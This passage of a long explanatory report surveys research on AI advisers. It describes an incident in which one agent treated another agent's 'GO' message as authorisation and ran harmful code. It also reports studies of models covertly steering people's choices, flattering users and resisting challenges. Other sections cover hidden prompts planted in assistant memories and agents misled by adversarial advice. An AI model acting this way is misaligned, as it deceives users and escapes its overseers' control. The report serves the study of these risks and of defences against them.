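A second run was useful because these agents, unlike the share-picking agents, could return to the original table. When only the first result was false, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of questions correctly in a single run. Running the task again from the start and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%. Telling the agent to verify the first answer on the second run gave 90%, though on a sample of 20 tasks human graders rated verification as highly as a plain second run.

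The results depended largely on whether the tool returned accurate data on the second look. In a smaller experiment with 24 questions, each tried twice, plain retries produced 48 correct answers out of 48 when the data was accurate, and agents that reviewed their earlier work produced 47. When the tool corrupted every relevant entry again, neither method produced any correct answers.

Some agents checked and still adopted the false answer. Tao and Yin found 101 such cases in 1,572 runs where corruption could recur. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. In the other 23, at least one check had returned an unaltered result, though it may not have contained enough information to correct the mistake.

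Most of the tables had a dozen rows or fewer, so the exact rates may be different for a company's much larger records. The difference between rereading and finding fresh evidence probably still holds. If the IT assistant rereads a poisoned log, it will find the same false diagnosis, so it would learn more by checking the server itself for the fault.

### Notes planted in memory

A note planted in an adviser's memory can outlast a false log entry. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were already trying to plant such notes. In 60 days of links from email traffic, they found more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies.

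The prompts sat behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Because the text appears where the user would normally type, the assistant may treat it as the user's own request. If it saves the instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

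All the companies were legitimate businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts were meant to save whole passages of advertising. Free software generates the buttons, and its makers market it as a way to become more visible in AI answers, much as makers of earlier tools promised higher search rankings.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures do not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note, how much later advice changed or whether anyone chose a different product. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after clicking a button is hypothetical. However, the search covered links in email, so it could have missed many buttons that people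 see only while browsing.

Users who think to check their assistant's saved memories can delete any they don't recognise, which makes a planted memory easier to remove than most kinds of compromise.

An adviser can also corrupt its own memory after reading false data. In one of Wu and colleagues' dialogues, the agent first recommended risky shares to a cautious investor because the shares' scores were false. By the third turn, it had taken those recommendations to mean that the investor accepted more risk, and it raised the saved risk tolerance from low to moderate. With accurate data, the saved tolerance was still low at the third turn. Memory was a smaller problem than the data, however. Unsuitable recommendations were just as common when the researchers restored a clean memory before every turn but kept the false data.

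Even an accurate note in an agent's memory can mislead it. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested seven leading models in 105 scenarios where the agent's memory recorded traits such as impatience or thrift. These traits affected how the agents used their tools even when the traits were irrelevant. If the IT assistant remembers that a manager likes to save money, it might choose a cheaper, less thorough security scan without mentioning the choice.

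### Owners and training

An adviser's owner can steer it without having to trick it, by writing an aim into the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, choosing which sources it may search, or training it on examples that favour certain products. Filters for planted text offer no protection against this, because the owner controls the system that would run them.

Jenkins and colleagues describe a financial agent designed to put profit or lower liability ahead of fair treatment. It might serve wealthy and vulnerable customers differently even if nobody at the company meant to discriminate. Their example is based on expert judgement and doesn't establish how well a hidden aim steers people's choices. Secrecy matters a good deal because customers who believe a bank's assistant is neutral have less reason to compare its recommendations with other funds than customers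 who know it recommends only the bank's own.

Training can bias a model's advice even when its owner didn't intend it. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) finds that language models consistently favour particular investments, such as Apple's shares, and that the bias is strongest when they recommend shares. Different models tend to favour different products, which is hard to explain by the investments' merits alone. According to the study, many people who ask for such advice know little about finance and are more likely to follow it.

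A preference for Apple falls well short of an aim, since a model might recommend a company only because its training text mentioned that company often and favourably. Training can also reward the wrong quality. Jenkins and colleagues cite research in which training models to satisfy users encouraged flattery over truth. An IT assistant with that habit might approve a manager's risky plan because the manager plainly likes it.

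The more serious possibility is that the model pursues an aim of its own and shapes its advice to serve it. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested recent models in simulated share trading and found, somewhat reassuringly, that they largely kept to their assigned goal even under deliberate pressure, although this robustness was brittle. This evidence is indirect, because a model could keep to every goal that testers can observe and still have another. Such an aim would also be harder to remove than a planted note, because it would be in the model itself rather than in a log entry that could be filtered or a saved memory that could be deleted.

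## Do recipients notice when the advice is wrong?

An AI adviser can misread a log or invent a fact even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. A recommendation-only system then relies on the recipient to catch the mistake. In several experiments, recipients missed most such mistakes, although specialists in one medical trial caught most of them.

### Why people don't check

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing. The IT assistant in the earlier example makes 2,000 recommendations a month, and the 20 bad ones could do $10,000 of damage. If a technician needs five minutes to check each recommendation, checking all of them takes about 167 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $10,000, as much as the damage it could prevent. If the assistant improves until only ten are bad, the same checking costs twice what it could save. A company may therefore sensibly check less as its assistant improves,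 which makes the remaining mistakes more likely to get through. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that gives a similar explanation, that people study an AI's reasons only when the likely benefit justifies the effort.

The wording of an answer may also discourage checking. A language model can state a guess as fluently as a fact, without the hesitation people often show when they are unsure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

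Often the recipient has nothing to check the advice against. If the assistant reports that 40 laptops lost their connection after an update, a technician who sees only that report can't tell whether the update came before the failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human review is meaningful only if the person can "independently see into the loop". Seeing the adviser's reasoning helps somewhat. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians gained more from a model that explained its reasoning step by step than from one that listed possible diagnoses, apparently because they could better judge whether the model was right.

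Having an answer available also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, those without AI declined 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

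Gaining ten cents for a correct answer and losing ten for a wrong one helped participants with AI a little. They asked it less often but still got only 17% right, compared with 33% for those without it. The advice also affected people who had not sought it. When it appeared automatically, the proportion of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions to make the model fail, so these results show how people treat a wrong answer but not how often they will receive one.

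### Doctors and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

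Three doctors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each participant belonged to. Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference was 18.3 points when the scorers counted only whether the physician's top diagnosis was correct.

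The averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The physicians who received flawed advice still scored 73% overall, so they did not copy everything they read.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result looks like the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a mistaken laboratory report will also diagnose less accurately, without any special deference to machines. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because both groups received AI advice.

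A better study would give two groups of doctors the same flawed recommendations, telling one group that the advice came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague. More mistakes in the AI group would be evidence of automation bias. If both groups made equally many mistakes, Zwaan and colleagues' explanation would be enough. A third group with no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Researchers could also record whether each doctor looked up the facts that contradicted the advice.

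The dispute matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If any plausible text would mislead doctors, a course on the weaknesses of AI will do little to help them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a different approach on 72 physicians. Under either explanation, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an adviser's mistakes will miss wrong diagnoses.

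Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions improved accuracy, so wrong suggestions reduced it by less than the full gap.

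Trials closer to ordinary practice are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of a model's responses contained clinically significant invented details. They usually spotted these, and made fewer errors with the model than without it. The 6.5% may leave out invented details they didn't notice, since it comes from their own reports. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help and found them nearly indistinguishable. That is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a serious mistake.

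Doctors' own accounts are uncertain evidence of whether they notice wrong advice. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee in general practice told interviewers, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Three participants in the same study acknowledged cases where an AI's answer had come close to influencing them strongly.

### Why deferring often pays

People defer to AI partly because it often improves their answers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how much good AI advice improved people's answers and how much bad advice worsened them. In three experiments, 1,372 participants solved puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

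Participants could ask a chatbot for help on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half the puzzles.

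A correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points and a faulty one lowered it by 14.3. If *p* is the proportion of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, access to it raises average accuracy when 25.2 × *p* > 14.3 × (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above about 0.36. An adviser that was right 95% of the time would raise accuracy by about 23 points if people used it in the same way. Deferring to such an adviser is reasonable for most puzzles, but it becomes dangerous when a few mistakes do far more harm than the correct answers do good, such as when one bad command wipes a server.

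Across the three experiments, participants who consulted a faulty chatbot accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. The 73.2% somewhat overstates how often the chatbot misled people. People without it got more than half the puzzles wrong, and its answer was the mistake people tend to make on these puzzles, so some participants would have made that mistake anyway. Those who chose to consult it may also have been the ones who were struggling.

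Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence from 65.3% to 77.0% in the first experiment, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall noticeably as they saw more faulty answers. A manager therefore can't rely on staff to say they feel unsure when the advice is bad.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. Rejection of faulty advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, though participants still accepted most of it. Acceptance of correct advice also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because the experiment combined pay with feedback, it cannot show which mattered more. Immediate feedback is also rare at work, where a technician may not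 learn for weeks that a recommended setting was wrong.

### Good advice that goes unused

Recipients can also do worse by rejecting correct advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who consulted a correct chatbot rejected its answer 7.3% of the time. In the second, those with no time limit failed to follow correct answers about 20% of the time. The rate was about 33% for those with 30 seconds per puzzle, perhaps partly because some ran out of time.

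Skilled recipients may gain little from advice even when the adviser would do better on its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. It is unclear from the scores whether the physicians rejected good suggestions or asked questions that didn't produce them.

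Members of the public can fail to get good advice from a chatbot in the first place. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,300 people in the UK to read about a medical problem, identify the condition and decide what to do. Those with chatbots named a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than those who used ordinary sources such as a web search (Scimex, *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*). In 30 of the conversations, the researchers found that people often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information and that the chatbot sometimes misled them (Nature Asia, 2026).

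Underuse makes a safeguard harder to judge, because a company could stop staff from adopting any bad advice by telling them to ignore the adviser, but it would lose all the good advice too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the pair did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, especially on decision tasks. If people reliably kept the good advice and discarded the bad, the pair should have done better than either.

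### Approval fatigue

A recipient may check the first recommendation carefully but barely read the hundredth. This loss of attention from answering repeated requests for permission is called approval fatigue. Most of the evidence is about programming agents that act after approval, but their users, like recipients of advice, have to notice the bad proposal among many good ones.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the technicians' 99% adoption rate, that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people refuse the requests they should refuse.

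Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the IT assistant's technicians did no better than the average tester, their review would prevent only about a seventh of the damage.

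Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to make human review look bad. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in an artificial setting, and may have taken less care than they would at work. But the artificial setting doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because it was just as artificial at the start.

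People may examine advice more carefully than permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, and a plan is easier to read than a single command and more like a recommendation. However, users may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the figure does not measure how many bad plans they catch.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavier users of agents hear about more problems. Many found supervision mentally demanding even though the agents had reduced their overall workload.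 The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people have little reason to overstate how often they skip close review.

Some requests also give the reviewer too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and reading the request carefully would not reveal the danger.

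*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than from growing trust. But users who approve actions automatically may still be watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent halfway through a long task, but it is less useful against a single command that does its damage in a second.

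### When another AI takes the advice

If a script carries out every recommendation automatically, like the earlier one that locked accounts, it carries out all the bad ones too. Calling such a system "only advice" means little, because no person can reject a recommendation before the script acts on it.

Unlike a script, an AI agent can refuse advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. The study first appeared in February 2026, and its October version covers six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model did three kinds of task: finding a safe download among real websites that included dangerous ones, choosing the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, and picking the one of four code changes that fixed a security hole. A second AI, GPT-5, had the correct answer and was instructed to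 send suggestions that would either help or mislead the model.

Without advice, the models completed between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised success by 19.9 percentage points, and harmful advice lowered it by 40.6. Doing well without advice did not reliably protect a model from harmful advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code changes. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only four website tasks and ten of each other kind. The harmful advice was deliberate, which probably makes it harder to resist than an honest mistake.

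The models could recognise bad advice when asked, but evidently they often didn't use this ability before acting. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each suggested action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54.

A short message can be enough to persuade a recipient, as happened during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's agents had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran the code, although the second agent had no authority to approve it.

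Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a warning in the agent's instructions that the advice might be manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, separates the agent's judgement from the adviser's words. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action as if there had been no advice.

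The harness then updates a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5. After one suggestion rated *v*, the new score is 0.5 + 0.25*v*² if the rating is positive and 0.5 − 0.25*v*² if it is negative. If the adviser and the agent favour different actions, the agent follows the adviser only when the trust score exceeds an estimate of the agent's own success rate. Suppose that rate is 0.7. A first suggestion rated −0.6 lowers trust to 0.41 and one rated +0.6 raises it only to 0.59, so the agent ignores the suggestion in both cases. It would follow a first suggestion only if the rating were above about 0.9.

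The table shows how advice changed the models' average success under each arrangement, in percentage points compared with no advice.

| Arrangement | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The harness removed most of the damage but also most of the benefit, leaving results close to what the models achieved with no adviser. That may be acceptable for an agent that already does well alone, but an organisation that needs the advice would gain little from the harness.

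Software can be a better recipient when its only job is to look for danger. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer.

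## Can an adviser with a hidden aim steer people's choices?

An adviser can have an aim that its users don't know about, whether from its owner, an outsider or its training. In experiments, AI systems with a hidden aim changed many people's choices, and most participants did not notice the steering. The effect was large when people chose an e-book or divided up an imaginary investment, but weak, and on one measure reversed, when they chose a health supplement.

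### Steering without lying

An adviser influences a decision by selecting what the recipient sees. Suppose a technician asks an IT assistant how to stop laptops losing their connection, and the assistant's owner sells a paid support plan. Five remedies would work, including the support plan and a free change of settings. The assistant lists three, starting with a full paragraph on the support plan and giving the other two a line each. It leaves out the free one. Every sentence in the answer can be true, so the technician could check them all without finding a mistake or learning about the free remedy.

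The assistant can also frame a risk to suit its owner. Suppose an old network driver fails on 1 laptop in 100 and a new one fails on 2 in 100. The assistant could report that the new driver doubles the failure rate or that it works on 98% of laptops. Both are accurate, but a technician who reads only the first is less likely to install the new driver.

Framing can change decisions even when nobody intends it to. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries made the reviews sound more positive.

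*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) sorts hidden intentions in language models into ten categories. One is advertising that looks like a helpful recommendation. Another is steering users away from sensitive topics to protect an institution's reputation. This steering works entirely by omission. The paper also describes a 2023 experiment in which an assistant set up to favour one viewpoint changed what people wrote and, afterwards, their own attitudes.

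An adviser can also influence people after they object to its advice. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a language model's analysis, the model tended to add more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. This makes questioning the adviser before acting a weaker check on a recommendation-only system.

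Small changes in how advice is presented may influence AI agents even more than people. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports that AI agents responded to such changes much more strongly than people did in a study by Cherep and colleagues, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026).

### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much a hidden commercial aim can change people's choices. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book, but because of a practical problem after the experiment, the researchers paid them its price instead.

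A fifth of the books each participant saw were secretly "sponsored". The researchers chose these at random, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest chatted with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The model searched the catalogue for them, and each search returned five books, one of them sponsored.

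The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the steering. The second measure is explained below.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
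| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion raised the proportion of participants who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chat, changing the choices of about one in three. Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chat could easily be due to chance, so neither placement nor the chat format explains the increase. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

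The models almost always praised the sponsored books and often linked them to the reader's stated tastes. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. A fact-checker looking for outright falsehoods would have caught little of the steering, because demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Plausible claims that the catalogue did not support, such as that a book was critically acclaimed, were 43 points more common.

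The tactics most closely associated with participants choosing a sponsored book made the other books less appealing, either by attaching warnings to them or by describing them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation, and some readers may have both prompted more warnings and been easier to persuade. Praise showed no such link, but the models used it so often that a link would have been very hard to detect.

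### Did people want the books?

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people the model had merely pressured should have been more likely to take the money.

Indifference would explain the result equally well, because people who don't mind which option they get are easy to steer. Many participants may not have cared much which book they chose. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

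The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The proportion who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, compared with 1 point in the search group. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it, but some evidently valued it less after learning why the model had recommended it.

### Influence and stealth

Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants after the task whether the system had steered them and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the average proportion of named books that were sponsored, with participants who reported no steering scored as zero. When the model openly persuaded, 22.3% of participants reported steering, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. Accuracy was low mainly because most participants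 didn't notice the steering, as those who did usually named the right books.

Telling the models to hide their intent made the steering harder to notice but weaker. The share of participants who reported steering fell to 14.6%. The models made fewer appeals to the reader's personal tastes and almost stopped giving the rival books flat descriptions. Changes in tactics accounted for a little over half of the lost influence.

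Compared with the neutral chat, open persuasion added about 34 percentage points to the proportion choosing a sponsored book, and hidden persuasion added about 14, a drop of 60%. The gain in detection accuracy over the neutral chat also fell by roughly 60%, from about 14 points to about 6. The models' hidden persuasion was less noticeable mainly because it was weaker.

Whether an owner would accept that trade depends on what happens when someone notices the steering. If suspicious customers just ignore the recommendation, the owner does best with open persuasion, since far more people follow the recommendation than notice the steering. If one complaint could lead to a public scandal, the weaker, quieter version is safer. Even then, about 15% of participants in the hidden group reported steering when asked, though fewer would probably have raised it unprompted.

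### Why a label did little

Salvi and colleagues tested whether marking advertisements as sponsored, as many online shops do, would protect people in a chat. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and they labelled those books throughout. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or labels.

The difference was not statistically significant, but given the margins of error, the results are compatible with labels reducing the effect of persuasion by anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left most of that effect in place. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others, because the unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February.

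A label identifies the sponsored book but doesn't show how a model steers people through its descriptions of the other books. If a model warns that an unsponsored novel is slow and hard to follow, nothing marks that warning as part of the advertising. The models used almost the same tactics when sponsored books were labeled, but they sometimes also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Participants may also have understood the labels and liked the books anyway, in which case their choice was informed. Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Detection accuracy was only 35.1%, even though the labels revealed the answer. And after the researchers explained the experiment, willingness to keep the books fell as much in the labelled group as in the unlabelled one, so the labelled group apparently learned something they had not learned from the labels.

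A user who suspects steering may get more protection by changing what the model writes. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of about 30 tokens (word fragments) stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, except when those products were harmful. The test measured what the models recommended, so it does not show what people would have chosen.

### When the promoted option is harmful

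The sponsored books were ordinary books, so choosing one did the reader little harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could steer people towards options that would hurt them. The study used hypothetical choices to avoid real harm.

The 233 participants each worked through three situations. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Each choice had one suitable option and three harmful ones. One harmful option showed signs of a scam, such as having few reviews and being available only by pre-order. Another exceeded the buyer's budget and needs, and the third had a low initial price but a costly subscription. Other participants dealt with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, where the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

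Participants rated the four options, talked to an AI agent running on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral agent tried to help. The researchers gave a second agent a hidden aim by promising it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options, and none for the suitable one. A third agent had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as inducing guilt or creating false urgency.

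The table shows the share of cases in which the participant came to prefer a harmful option, and the share of participants whose written comments mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and listed tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Harmful shift, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Suspicion, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
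| Suspicion, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The abstract of the first version gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim. The table's figures are more trustworthy because they match the paper's full breakdown of outcomes, which adds up to 100%. The abstract of the latest version drops these percentages and instead reports whether participants rated the harmful option the agent promoted above the suitable one. It gives odds ratios, which divide the odds of that outcome with a manipulative agent by the odds with the neutral one. For purchases, the ratios are 5.24 for the hidden aim alone and 7.96 for the hidden aim combined with the tactics. For emotional problems, they are 5.52 and 5.71.

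The listed tactics made no difference to the percentages, but the later odds ratios and the changes in participants' ratings of each option suggest that the tactics may have helped somewhat with purchases. They also seem to have made participants more suspicious of the agent, since more than twice as many mentioned an ulterior motive in their comments on purchases. That fits the trade-off between influence and stealth in the e-book experiment, although Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants directly whether the agent had steered them.

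An owner evidently doesn't need expertise in manipulation to steer people. But even the agent without the list had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply, and it had the user's personality test results. A bank that only told its assistant to favour the bank's own funds might get a weaker effect.

The harmful shifts also include people who already preferred one harmful option before the conversation and moved to another. The neutral agent moved participants to the suitable purchase in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative agents, which is the clearest sign of lost benefit. Even with the neutral agent, more than a quarter of cases ended in a harmful shift.

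### Conversation compared with one-sided reading

People also change their minds when they read one-sided material, so part of a manipulative chatbot's effect may come from presenting only one side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separated that part from the effect of the chatbot's manipulation. The team, at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

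Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. A control group read cards that favoured one side, while the others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them of one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the rest.

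The table covers only people who started on the side opposite the one the cards or model favoured, and shows how many had switched sides by the end.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal, told not to deceive | Model with a hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

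For investments and policies, conversation changed considerably more minds than cards did. The model that the researchers had told not to deceive was almost as persuasive as the manipulative one, and the small differences could be due to chance. Rules against false statements would therefore have removed little of the model's influence on these topics.

The health results were much weaker. The model told not to deceive changed no more minds than the cards. Among people who already leaned towards the supplement it favoured, half of those who used the model became much more convinced, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. The manipulative model changed somewhat more minds than the cards but did no better at strengthening existing views.

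One reason may be that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive and made the model look weak by comparison. The investment cards gave analysts' opinions, and the policy cards resembled search results. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The results may therefore reflect the cards and this particular model more than how people make decisions about health.

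Trust may also have played a part. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision. When the model was told not to deceive, the average rating was 3.8 out of 5 for investments but 2.7 for health. Many people evidently believed that a model with a hidden goal was trying to help them, and this belief was strongest for investments, where the model changed the most minds.

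### Manipulative wording as a warning sign

A company could try to detect a manipulative adviser by searching its answers for pressure tactics. Akbulut and colleagues tested how useful that would be by counting eight kinds of manipulative cue in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model told not to deceive, but the two models were about equally persuasive on policy.

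Participants were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't establish causation, because the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The counts are also uncertain because another AI model did the counting. It agreed with expert judgements in 95% of clear cases, but with ordinary human judgements in only 57% of cases chosen to be difficult. A search for manipulative wording might catch a clumsy adviser but miss one that calmly states some true facts and leaves out others.

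Akbulut and colleagues found clear differences between countries, mainly between India and the other two. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were less likely to become more convinced but more likely to commit to an action, such as signing a petition. These comparisons combine participants who read cards with those who talked to the model, so they don't show that AI is more persuasive in one country than in another.

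### From experiments to real decisions

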